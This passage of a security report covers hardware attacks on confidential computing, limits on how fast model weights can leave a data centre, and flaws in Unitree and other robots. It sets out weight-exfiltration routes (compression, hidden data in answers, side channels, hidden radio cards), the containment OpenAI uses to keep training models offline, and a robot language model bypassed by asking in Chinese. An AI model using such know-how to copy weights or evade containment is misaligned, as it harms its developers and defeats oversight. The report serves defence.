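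All three attacks exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. If a processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same. An observer can't read the data directly but can recognise repeated values, and WireTap and TEE.fail used these repetitions to work out secret keys. Battering RAM instead made two addresses lead to the same physical memory, which let the researchers access protected data through an address that should not have reached it.

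Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided the problem by changing the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, manufacturers gave this up on servers when they raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. An eight-chip AI server needs far more than 512 megabytes, so going back to the old method isn't practical.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen file. Chuang and colleagues could use a key from a genuine, fully updated Intel machine to sign a report stating that any software was running under full protection, even when it had none. If a key server accepts that report, it sends the model's decryption key to the attacker's computer. The attacker needs to touch a genuine machine only once and can then use the stolen key elsewhere until someone revokes it.

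The attack also undermined Nvidia's attestation, though the team extracted no keys from Nvidia's chips. They presented an attestation from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as their own, and passed Nvidia's check while running AI software with no protection. The check apparently relies on the processor to confirm which AI chip it is connected to, so a forged processor report makes the chip's genuine report misleading.

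The attacks still require someone at the machine. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff at data centres as one possible route and warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, puts the time needed for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes. Guards who arrive within five minutes should stop a stranger, but a technician on a scheduled repair has enough time to finish the attack.

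### The manufacturers' reply and the work of 2026

Intel and AMD both responded that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel (2025) noted that it had published this limit in 2021 and said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the later attack, which affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

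An ordinary update can't fix the problem because the encryption method is built into the processor. Intel recommends a setting on its fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors that checks whether someone has altered memory. This helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but probably not against attacks like TEE.fail, where the attacker only watches the signals.

The manufacturers' position is consistent, but many customers use confidential computing because they don't want to trust the server's operator. It protects their data better from the operator's software and remote administrators than from the operator's technicians. Confidential computing is a useful extra layer for a laboratory with its own guarded hall, but a laboratory that rents servers in another company's building depends on that company's locks and staff much more than the product descriptions suggest.

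One response is to check who is looking after the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation issue a certificate for the unique identity number in each of its processors. Before releasing a key, the key server checks that the attestation report comes from a processor on the organisation's list. This stops an attacker from using a report from a processor bought second-hand. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines, and the method is also designed for AMD and Arm processors. Intel and AMD have similar schemes, but each company's scheme works only with its own processors, and AMD's seems to be only for cloud companies.

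Sakurai's method assumes that attackers can't touch the organisation's own machines. A dishonest technician who extracts a key from a listed processor could forge reports that pass, because the identity number would match. The organisation can revoke that processor's certificate without waiting for the manufacturer, but first it has to find out that someone opened the server. Sakurai did not expect manufacturers to fix the underlying hardware soon.

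Some attacks on confidential computing don't need physical access, so guards and cages don't help against them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone. The processor derives its attestation keys from this secret, so whoever has it can presumably forge reports showing that it runs the latest firmware. Milan dates from 2021, and an owner who still uses it to protect unreleased weights should move those weights to newer processors.

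### Seals, stronger cases and erasing keys

Tamper evidence shows that someone has opened a machine, tamper resistance makes it harder to open, and tamper response makes the machine react, usually by erasing its keys.

A numbered seal across the edge of the case is the cheapest form of tamper evidence, but it is useful only if someone records the number and checks it later. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported quick, low-tech ways to defeat more than 200 kinds of seal. A switch that logs each opening of the case directly to another machine is a good addition, because an intruder then has to defeat both the seal and the switch.

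Tamper resistance includes unusual screws, reinforced cases and circuits set in hard resin. Soldering memory to the board would make it much harder to fit an interposer. These measures also slow down repairs. In a large cluster where parts fail every day, a technician may need an hour instead of five minutes to replace a module, or may have to throw away the whole board.

Tamper response offers the strongest protection because it erases the keys before an intruder who opens the case can steal them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists erasing sensitive data as one possible response but leaves the choice of mechanism to each organisation. It requires tamper protection everywhere data is unencrypted on the AI chips in a weight enclave, including their computing cores, so protecting only the small component that stores the keys is not enough.

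The main cost of erasing keys comes from false alarms, because vibration, heat or a faulty sensor can also trigger it. A laboratory with 1,000 servers, each with eight AI chips, would have 20 false alarms a year if each server's sensor gave one every 50 years. If each alarm stopped a training run across all 8,000 chips for an hour, the lost computing time would cost $16,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If the erased server then waited two weeks for the manufacturer to restore its identity key, that would add about $5,400. The total would be about $430,000 a year.

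If theft of the weights would cost the laboratory $500 million, erasing keys pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of theft by 0.09 percentage points. Erasing them could be worthwhile for a weight enclave, but not for a university cluster running published models, where false alarms would cost more than the weights are worth.

The disruption depends largely on which keys the server erases. If it erases only the temporary keys for the current job, it can request new ones after a technician has inspected it, without the two-week wait. Destroying the identity key protects better against attacks on that key, but the server should do this only on stronger evidence, such as two sensors triggering together. No server should hold the only copy of a key that decrypts a checkpoint, because a false alarm caused by a loose screw could then destroy months of training.

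Tamper response also gives a saboteur an easy way to stop work, since kicking a rack may be enough to trigger it. Legitimate repairs need a maintenance mode that turns the sensors off. Technicians will sometimes forget to turn them back on, so the mode should require dual authorisation and end automatically after a few hours. If a server has been in maintenance mode for a week, these controls aren't working.

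### Gaps in current AI chips

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that an AI chip should be able to protect itself even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. The draft finds that Blackwell does not meet this requirement, because it relies on the processor's protected area to isolate its memory and verify the code it runs. The attacks of 2025 broke the processor's protection, which makes this gap more serious. The draft also notes that AI chip makers, like Intel and AMD, exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop.

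Another gap is that an attacker might combine several approved operations to produce a result that nobody approved. For example, one operation could select part of the weights, another could convert them into a different format, and a third could write them out as ordinary results. Checking the signature on each operation would not reveal anything wrong. The SL5 draft suggests two remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a research design in which the chip's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, without having to trust the processor. The other is to merge many small operations into a few large ones and check those for leaks, which doesn't require the chip maker's help but means more work for the company's programmers.

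Attestation has gaps as well. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer using several Blackwell chips can check that the chips are in protected mode but can't yet verify the software that manages the connections between them or the routes it has set up. Most components of Nvidia's system are closed, which limits outside checks of its design, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security study, had to reconstruct how the system works.

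Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the company's newer Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing to an entire rack. That should leave fewer unprotected links between chips. But covering more chips does not by itself make them independent of the processor or add tamper protection. The SL5 task force lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

### What a buyer can do now

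Owners can't fix the chips, but they can make it harder to reach them and easier to notice when someone has.

Operators should start by disabling every port the server doesn't need, in its firmware settings and with a physical blocker. A technician may turn a port back on for a repair and forget about it. Staff can check for this by plugging a harmless USB device into a few servers each month and seeing whether any respond.

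BMCs belong on their own network, which administrators reach through one well-protected computer. Some servers move the BMC to the ordinary network if someone unplugs its dedicated cable, so the owner should turn this feature off. Regularly scanning the ordinary network for BMC login pages will show any BMCs that have ended up there by mistake.

Each BMC also needs its own password. For years, manufacturers shipped whole product lines with the same default, which anyone could look up. Many now set a different one for each server but print it on a label on the case, where a visitor can photograph it. Owners should change it before connecting the server. Those with thousands of servers need to use a password manager or give each administrator a certificate.

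Before accepting a delivery of AI chips for a weight enclave, the buyer should test a sample to confirm the security features work. The SL5 draft recommends checking that the processor can't read the chip's protected memory, that attestation gives valid results and that the chip rejects unsigned code. These tests will reveal features that came switched off or that an engineer disabled to fix a fault.

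Technicians should photograph the inside of each server when it arrives, especially the memory slots, then seal the case. After every repair, someone other than the person who did the work should compare the inside with the photographs and fit a new seal. This check will find an interposer that is still there, but not one that somebody fitted and removed during the same visit, so the owner also has to compare the case-opening log with the repair schedule.

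If the log shows an opening that nobody can explain, staff should assume someone has copied the server's keys, even if nothing inside looks different. They should revoke the server's credentials, remove its processors from the list the key server accepts, and replace any model decryption keys the opened server received. If they only inspected the server and put it back into service, a stolen attestation key would still work.

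## Limiting how fast model weights can leave the building

An intruder who controls a server with readable weights still has to get them out of the building. Weights are much larger than the text a model writes, so an owner can limit the outgoing connection to the speed the text needs. Copying the weights over that connection then takes weeks or months, even if nobody notices the intruder.

### How long a copy takes

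Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. The time a thief needs is

copying time = size in bits ÷ bits sent per second

Copying 1 terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

The slower link can still carry a lot of text. Seventeen bits can identify any token in a vocabulary of about 131,000, so 1 megabit a second carries about 59,000 tokens a second. Nearly 1,200 people could receive answers at once at 50 tokens a second each, which is faster than most people read. Sending the answers as ordinary text would take roughly twice as much data.

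A thief can shorten the copying time by compressing the weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the file a quarter of the size, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the copying time from 93 days to 23. The thief can also save time by sending different parts of the file over several outgoing links at once.

| Outgoing capacity | Full copy | Copy compressed fourfold | Tokens a second |
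|---|---|---|---|
| One link at 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 590 million |
| One link at 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 6 hours | 5.9 million |
| Ten links at 1 megabit a second | 9 days | 2.3 days | 590,000 |
| One link at 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days | 59,000 |

The owner therefore has to limit the total across all links, including those at other sites that hold the same model. If ten links are each limited to 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls all ten can finish copying a compressed model over a long weekend, even though each limit looks strict on its own.

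One way to choose the limit is to decide how long the weights need to stay secret. If newer models will make them uninteresting after a year, and the thief can compress them fourfold, the limit has to be about 63 kilobits a second. That allows 3,700 tokens a second, which may be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot.

The owner can allow more traffic if monitoring is good. If staff reliably find an intruder within a week, a limit of 1 megabit a second lets out at most 76 gigabytes, which is about 30% of the compressed file. The intruder probably couldn't run a model with most of its weights missing.

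A public service is much harder to protect this way. If it sends out a terabyte of answers a day, its links need to carry at least 93 megabits a second, and a thief who used all of that capacity could copy the full model in a day, though customers would notice immediately that their answers had stopped. A thief who used a tenth of the capacity would need ten days, or two and a half with compression, and the extra traffic might pass for normal growth. For such a service, the limit gives the monitoring team a few days to catch the theft but can't replace monitoring.

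### Weight enclaves

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* puts the limit at the boundary of the weight enclave and calls for hardware to enforce it. This makes sense because an intruder with an administrator's account could change a software setting. Training, answering requests and studying the model's internal workings all happen inside the enclave. Other research happens on a larger protected network, which has no connection to outside networks either.

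Owners can reduce the enclave's outgoing traffic by processing results before they leave. The draft suggests removing the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning for a 200-token answer, this cuts the traffic to one-eleventh. It also suggests having the protected model write only the plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

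The larger network can span several sites. The draft requires traffic between them to pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Cables carrying enclave traffic out of the secure room also need hardened, alarmed conduits, even if the traffic is encrypted.

The task force has not yet set a figure for the limit. It also has not decided whether an enclave needs its own building, or whether a separate room or rack is enough.

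The limit is likely to weaken through temporary exceptions. An engineer might raise it for an urgent backup and forget to lower it, or a contractor might install a maintenance link that nobody counts. The draft recommends bandwidth accounting, which can reveal the first problem. If the enclave produced 100 million tokens yesterday, they should have taken about 213 megabytes, so staff need to explain a meter reading of 300 megabytes. To find an uncounted link, someone has to trace the cables.

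A thief can also hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers through small choices of wording. Hidden data still counts towards the limit, so the table's minimum copying times still apply. Rerunning a random sample of requests on a separate machine may expose answers that the model would not have written. The comparison must allow for small differences between machines, so a very slow leak could still get through.

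### One-way links and carried drives

A data diode is typically an optical cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A diode pointing into an enclave can deliver training data at full speed without giving a thief a way to send anything back through it. The receiver can't confirm to the sender that a file arrived intact, so the sender has to include extra data for repairing errors or send the file more than once.

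A data diode controls the direction of traffic but not the amount. A data centre that runs a model for users needs a path in for questions and a path out for answers, and the weights could leave through the path out. A diode on the outgoing cable stops an attacker from sending commands in through it, but the owner still needs to limit how fast data can leave.

RAND's design for highly secure inference data centres combines diodes, strict separation between the parts of the system, and formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification. Such proofs are practical only for small designs that rarely change, which is probably one reason the software is fixed. RAND says owners could build these centres today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that the restrictions make them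 unsuitable for general use.

In their roadmap for a data centre protected against state attackers, Comer and Young started from the losses the owner wanted to prevent and removed every step and feature that the work didn't need. The resulting facility has no networking, accepts only restricted physical inputs and runs intermittently. That might suit a government office that can wait overnight for an analysis, but it wouldn't work for a chatbot, which has to respond to users immediately.

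If a transfer out of an enclave is too large for the limited link, the SL5 draft requires it to travel on an encrypted drive. The key should travel separately, in case someone loses or steals the drive. A 20-terabyte drive on a five-hour journey moves data at an average of almost 9 gigabits a second. Because this route avoids the link's speed limit, copying weights to a drive needs the same two approvals as any other export.

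### What an isolated site gives up

The biggest loss under a bandwidth limit is the ability to train one model across several sites. Each site calculates weight updates from its share of the data, and the sites must then combine them. An uncompressed update can be about as large as the model, so sending a one-terabyte update over a 1-megabit-per-second link would take 93 days. The SL5 draft also prohibits direct network connections between enclaves at different sites.

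Carrying the updates on drives solves the volume problem but not the delay. A training run that normally combines updates every ten seconds does so 8,640 times a day, while a courier might allow it only once a day. Between deliveries, the sites' copies of the model diverge, and the combined model may be worse as a result.

The draft's one suggestion, which it calls speculative, is to use daily deliveries for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Sites can make many of those attempts independently, so this kind of training may tolerate less frequent updates. A laboratory that can't make this approach work would have to train at a single site, which would need all the electricity in one place and give a saboteur one target instead of several.

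Selling access to the model may also become difficult. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company can still answer outside requests at SL5. Losing customers would matter less to a laboratory that uses its most capable models mainly for its own research. A company that depends on subscriptions could keep its newest model in the enclave and sell access to an older one from ordinary data centres, with weaker protection for the older weights.

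### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025, alongside its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic said its security systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested that someone was copying weights. It hoped eventually to make the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being caught. Anthropic gave no figure for the limits in the announcement, so outsiders can't calculate from it how long a copy would take.

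To set limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The limits were among more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic said at the time that its first implementation would almost certainly be imperfect. Rinberg, who has studied the method with four co-authors, also describes Anthropic as having adopted upload limits to prevent theft of its weights.

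OpenAI has disconnected the training of its most advanced models from the internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes offline environments for training and testing these models. The change followed a series of incidents, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) attributes the change to the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure.

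On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles models from training to release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a research job to stop, which halts the model's output within 35 seconds.

These measures are mainly meant to keep a model in, but the lack of a connection also makes theft harder. They apply to research, whereas a released model has to run on servers customers can reach. The 35-second stop may not affect a person copying files, because it halts only the model's output. If an operator could cut a 10-gigabit link in 35 seconds, about 44 gigabytes would still get out after the order, or 4% of the one-terabyte model. On a 1-megabit link, about 4 megabytes would get out.

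### What a speed limit can't stop

Limiting outbound bandwidth protects data only if it is much larger than the normal traffic. A 256-bit secret key crosses a 1-megabit-per-second link in about a quarter of a millisecond, and a 10-kilobyte file describing a new training method takes less than a tenth of a second. A thief who already has an encrypted backup drive containing the model needs to send only the key through the limited link to get the whole model. The keys that decrypt backups therefore belong in a hardware security module.

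Research secrets need different protection. RAND warns that defending them against the most capable states could require isolated facilities, restrictions on remote work, government support, and years of preparation.

Small models are also exposed. A thief could copy a 10-gigabyte model, which could run on a good laptop, over a 1-megabit-per-second link in 22 hours. If a company customizes a published model by adding a 200-megabyte file of its own changes, copying that file would take 27 minutes. A model that produces video may need more capacity for its legitimate answers than a safe limit allows. The SL5 draft says owners in such cases need other controls.

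A limit on network transfers doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out the door, so it depends on guards, searches and two-person rules at the exit. It also depends on no other copies existing elsewhere. In 2025, Thiergart said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, warns that monitoring every optical cable out of a cluster may not be enough, because someone could smuggle data out by another physical path. How much this matters depends on the path's speed. A program that signals one bit a second by varying a server's power use would need about 250,000 years to send the terabyte of weights, but just over four minutes to send a key. A hidden wireless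 card at 10 megabits a second, ten times the speed of the official link, could send the weights in nine days. Operators protecting weights should therefore look for radio transmitters first.

Finally, a rival can train its own model to imitate the original's answers, which is called distillation. The SL5 draft counts a model's answers among the assets to protect for this reason. The 1-megabit link can carry 59,000 tokens a second, or about 5 billion a day, so even a strict limit leaves plenty of material for imitation. The rival doesn't get the original weights, and its copy may be worse at tasks that the collected answers don't cover, but a paying customer can collect answers without breaking in. Limits on each customer's account and checks for coordinated accounts are more useful here than a limit on the building. Removing the model's reasoning from its answers also helps, because it gives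 the rival less to learn from.

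## Deciding who may command a robot

A data centre that guards model weights can refuse nearly every outside command, but a robot has to accept commands from the people who set it up, direct it, update it and repair it, usually by radio. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports on a new database of robot flaws, most of which attackers could exploit without touching the machine. An owner therefore needs a list of every way the robot can receive commands, including those used only on the first day.

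### Seven routes to one robot

| Route | What it must check | What can happen without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld controller | This controller belongs to this robot, and each command is new and unaltered | Someone nearby forges commands or replays old ones |
| Phone app | Who is using it and what their role allows | Malicious software on the phone drives the robot |
| Bluetooth set-up | Somebody is standing at the robot and has put it in set-up mode | A stranger behind a wall sets it up again |
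| Local network | Each device and program has its own credential and permissions | Any guest on the Wi-Fi can send commands |
| Maker's cloud | This account has rights over this particular robot | One customer controls another customer's robot |
| Update server | The maker signed the file, and it is newer than the installed version | Altered software takes over the robot permanently |
| Maintenance account | A named technician has permission for this visit | One default password opens every unit |

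If an owner blocks the maker's cloud but leaves Bluetooth set-up running, the robot is protected from distant attackers but still exposed to an attacker within Bluetooth range, such as someone in the car park.

Even expensive machines can lack these checks. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists three high-severity flaws in a four-legged robot that the US Air Force has used in exercises. One flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), is that the link between the robot and its operator has no cryptographic protection. An attacker on the same network can therefore disconnect the operator and take over. The operator would see only a lost connection, which is common enough with radio that few people would suspect an attack.

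Phone apps need extra care because a robot can't detect whether someone has tampered with the phone. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, lets owners of its Go2 robot dog write small programs in an app. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27510* (2026), the robot ran those programs with full privileges and never checked whether anyone had altered them on the phone. A robot should run such programs in a sandbox that lets them request movements but not change the system.

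### Unitree's robots, September 2025 to December 2026

Unitree has the longest public record of security flaws of any maker of legged robots. This is partly because researchers can afford its robots, as Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). A competitor may have a shorter record because fewer people have looked for flaws in its robots.

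On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a way to take full control of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids from within Bluetooth range. The attack combined three flaws. All the robots used the same encryption key for Wi-Fi set-up, which Makris had already published in July. They accepted anyone who could encrypt one fixed word with that key as an authorised user. They also passed the Wi-Fi name and password to the operating system without checking them, so an attacker could put a command in either field and the robot would run it.

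The four models shared the vulnerability because their firmware comes from the same code, according to NVD (2025), the American government's database of security flaws. The researchers also warned that the attack could spread by itself, with each compromised robot attacking others in Bluetooth range. If each compromised robot took over another every ten minutes, a hypothetical rate, the attack could spread from one robot to all 40 in a warehouse within an hour.

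The researchers first wrote to Unitree in May. AHA!, which coordinated part of the disclosure, records in its advisory *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that Unitree said in July that a fix might take years. The company then stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! checked recent updates on 7 October and found that they did not fix the flaw.

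Alias Robotics published its assessment of the G1 in the same month. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a second shared key, which protected the robot's configuration files. The robot's programs exchanged unencrypted messages, so someone on the same local network could read camera, microphone and laser-scanner data. The team told Unitree before publishing, but Unitree does not appear to have announced a fix for either problem.

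The assessment's finding about data sent to outside servers needs more caution. The team recorded ten minutes of traffic and decoded status reports of about 4.6 kilobytes, covering the battery, joints and running services. It could not confirm that sound or video left the robot. It also measured about 1 megabit a second on the main connection, roughly 8,000 times the rate needed to send one such report every 300 seconds. The measured rate may reflect short bursts, but if it doesn't, most of the traffic remains unexplained.

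The team nevertheless called the G1's security the most mature it had seen in a commercial robot. In comparing the G1 with the rest of the industry, the team wrote that the robot has no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts the paper's main finding. Alias sells robot security, so it has some interest in describing the whole industry as weak.

The next flaw was in firmware updates. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), published in February, reports that Unitree encrypted its firmware files with a key that anyone could work out from values stored in the robot's update software. An attacker could therefore decrypt an update, change it and re-encrypt it, and the robot would accept it as genuine. According to NVD (2026), the flaw seemed to affect everything Unitree was selling at the time.

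An attacker still had to get the altered file onto the robot, and nobody had published a way to do that without the owner noticing. The flaw is most dangerous when combined with another, because someone who gains control for a minute can install software that survives later updates. AHA! did not tell Unitree before publishing the tool, citing the company's past hostility. Owners were left exposed with no fix in preparation, and none appears to have followed.

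In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, the research and teaching version of Unitree's G1 robot, on firmware up to 1.5.2. The first, CVE-2026-76639, requires an attacker to be on the robot's local network. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* attributes it to a control connection that required no login, a key that any program on the robot could read, and an upload function that let the sender choose where the robot saved a file.

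The second vulnerability, CVE-2026-76640, described by Paganini (2026) in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, requires an attacker only to be within Bluetooth range. Unitree had replaced the shared key on the G1 with a separate key for each robot. The robot gave its key to any nearby device in a form that only Unitree's servers could decrypt, but the servers decrypted it for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi settings and send more data than the robot had reserved memory for, which again led to full control.

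Unitree handled this report well, adding the ownership check within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000. The flaws in the robot itself were harder to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that it could not verify any fixed firmware version, and Unitree does not appear to have named one by early December. At the time of disclosure, anyone with an account registered to a robot could still recover that robot's key. That matters for a university where thirty students share one account, and for anyone who bought a robot that the seller never unlinked. Keys collected before July may also still work, unless the robots have since changed them.

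| Disclosed | Models | Where the attacker has to be | Kind of flaw | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Bluetooth set-up | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Bluetooth range | Shared key, trivial handshake, unchecked input | Unitree announced fixes; no complete fix confirmed |
| September 2025, Alias assessment | G1 | Local network, or in possession of any unit | Shared key, unencrypted internal messages | No fix confirmed |
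| February 2026, CVE-2026-1442 | Apparently all current models | At the robot, or in control of its updates | No signature on firmware | No fix confirmed |
| August 2026, CVE-2026-76639 | G1 EDU up to 1.5.2 | Local network | Missing login, unchecked file location | No fixed version confirmed |
| August 2026, CVE-2026-76640 | G1 EDU up to 1.5.2 | Bluetooth range | Missing ownership check, memory error | Cloud fixed; no fixed firmware confirmed |

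The same kinds of mistake keep recurring. In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reported on a demonstration in which a Unitree robot dog could still be made to run commands through its Wi-Fi password. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed a new command-injection flaw in the Go2 with a severity of 9.4 out of 10, though nobody was known to have exploited it. Fixing one faulty input at a time will probably not be enough while the set-up software that handles strangers' messages has full control of the robot.

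Owners can reduce the risk by keeping these robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turning Bluetooth off, as Mayoral-Vilches advises. Owners need both measures because an isolated Wi-Fi network does not stop a Bluetooth attack. They can check that Bluetooth is off by scanning for Bluetooth devices with a phone held near the robot, ideally after every update, since an update may turn it back on.

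### When a valid login opens other people's robots

The robots in the Bluetooth attacks did not verify who was connecting to them. Other makers have verified the user's identity correctly but failed to check whether that user was authorized to access the robot.

In August 2025, a researcher using the name BobDaHacker disclosed such a flaw at Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company whose robots carry food in restaurants and supplies in hospitals. Pudu's servers required a valid token, which a person could get from a trial account, but did not check which robots the token's holder was allowed to command. The researcher could have commanded Pudu robots anywhere in the world, cancelling deliveries or sending food to the wrong table. Pudu did not respond until the researcher contacted two large Japanese restaurant groups that used the robots. It then replied within two days and fixed the flaw.

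The token that Sammy Azdoufal extracted from his DJI vacuum also worked on thousands of other people's vacuums. The vacuums exchange messages with DJI's servers through a broker, a program that passes each message to whoever has subscribed to it, and this broker let any customer subscribe to every vacuum's messages. DJI encrypted the connection, but that only kept out people without an account. The company said it had found the problem itself in late January 2026 and corrected it on the servers on 8 and 10 February.

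Modern Robotics reports a similar fault in Shark vacuums, which could command each other. In that case, the danger comes from the robot's own credential, because anyone who buys a vacuum has one to extract.

| | Robot does not check who is calling | Cloud does not check whose robot it is |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Usually nearby | Anywhere with internet access |
| Robots within reach | Those in range, unless the attack spreads | Possibly every unit |
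| How the maker fixes it | New firmware on each robot | A change on the maker's servers |
| What the owner can do meanwhile | Turn off Bluetooth, isolate the network | Disconnect the robot from the cloud |

A missing check in the cloud is worse than a firmware flaw while it lasts, but it can be fixed in a day. The firmware flaw may remain for years on robots whose owners never install updates.

Makers can find most missing ownership checks with a simple test. They register one robot to each of two accounts, then repeat every request from the first account with the second robot's serial number. Each request should fail. The test has to cover rarely used functions, such as job histories and robot names. Makers should run it automatically before each release, since a programmer can easily forget the ownership check when adding a feature.

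### How common the flaws are

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, examined the whole system around the Unitree Go2, including its phone app, cloud service and hardware ports. They recorded Bluetooth and network traffic, took the app apart, altered requests to the cloud and connected to the robot's circuit board. They found ten flaws, which they call the "Ten Deadly Sins".

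Five of the ten flaws concern set-up and connections. Besides the shared key and the trivial handshake, set-up exposed the owner's Wi-Fi password, the app accepted any server's certificate as genuine, and every robot had the same simple password for remote administration. Four more concern the software above that layer. The language model refused some abusive requests in English but accepted them in Chinese, the app passed on commands from any other app on the phone, and faults in the cloud let a stranger claim a robot or remove its owner. The tenth flaw let anyone with a USB cable read and replace all the robot's software.

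Only one of the ten flaws involves the language model, which supports the team's argument that improving the model's behavior would not make such a robot secure. The researchers call all ten flaws previously undocumented, but Makris had published the same shared key five months earlier. They also studied a single model and give no success rates for the attacks.

Some of the same researchers contributed to a larger study, *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 507 Android apps that control physical devices, including vacuums, drones, robot arms and wearables. They converted each app back into readable code and searched it automatically for five kinds of mistake, including outdated algorithms, secrets stored in the code and unencrypted connections.

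The search produced 12,975 findings, or about 26 per app. The team checked 244 of them by hand and confirmed 197 (80.74%). If that rate held throughout, about 10,500 findings would be real. The rate ranged across product types from 88% for service robots to 64% for wearable devices, which most people would not call robots. A small number of apps accounted for a large share of the findings, so the average does not describe a typical app well.

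A confirmed finding also may not give an attacker a way to take over a robot. An outdated algorithm, for example, may do no harm where it only detects accidental errors. The case studies give clearer evidence of the risk. One service-robot app contained the private key meant to prove that a command came from a genuine app, so anyone who downloaded the app had the key. An app for a robot arm sent its commands unencrypted, which would let someone on the network alter them.

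Li and colleagues think makers do this for practical reasons. A drone has to work in a field without internet access, where the app can't get a fresh key from a server, so programmers put a permanent one in the code. Encryption also delays live video, and many firms reuse old software from their suppliers, along with its flaws. The researchers reported one hard-coded key to Unitree, which acknowledged the problem and began working on a fix.

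The need to work offline helps explain these shortcuts but is a weak excuse for them, because two devices side by side can agree on a new key without a server. Bluetooth has included a method for this since 2014.

### One key or 10,000

Suppose a maker sells 10,000 robots and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that somebody extracts its key. The chance that at least one key leaks is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

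| | One shared key | A different key in each robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one leak in a year | 63% | 63% |
| Robots that one leaked key opens | 10,000 | 1 |
| Average number of robots exposed in a year | About 6,300 | 1 |
| Robots that need a new key after one leak | 10,000 | 1 |

The comparison makes the shared key look safer than it is, because far more people will try to steal a key that works on 10,000 robots than a key that works on one. If the maker puts the shared key in a phone app, attackers can get it without buying a robot. Replacing the key also takes time. If 95% of owners install an update within the first month, 500 robots will still accept the old key after that.

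Giving each robot a unique key adds some work in the factory. At 30 seconds per robot, 10,000 robots take about 83 hours, which adds very little to the cost of building them. The maker also needs a database of which key belongs to which robot, which becomes a target for attackers. It should hold only public keys, so that someone who steals it can't use it to impersonate a robot.

A maker can also calculate each robot's key from its serial number and one master secret. The keys will differ, but anybody who learns the secret can calculate them all. Buyers should ask how the factory generates the keys, because comparing two robots would not reveal this.

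### From the factory to the second owner

Each robot should generate its own private key in the factory, and that key never leaves the robot. The robot should generate it inside a root of trust, the protected hardware component that checks on servers also rely on.

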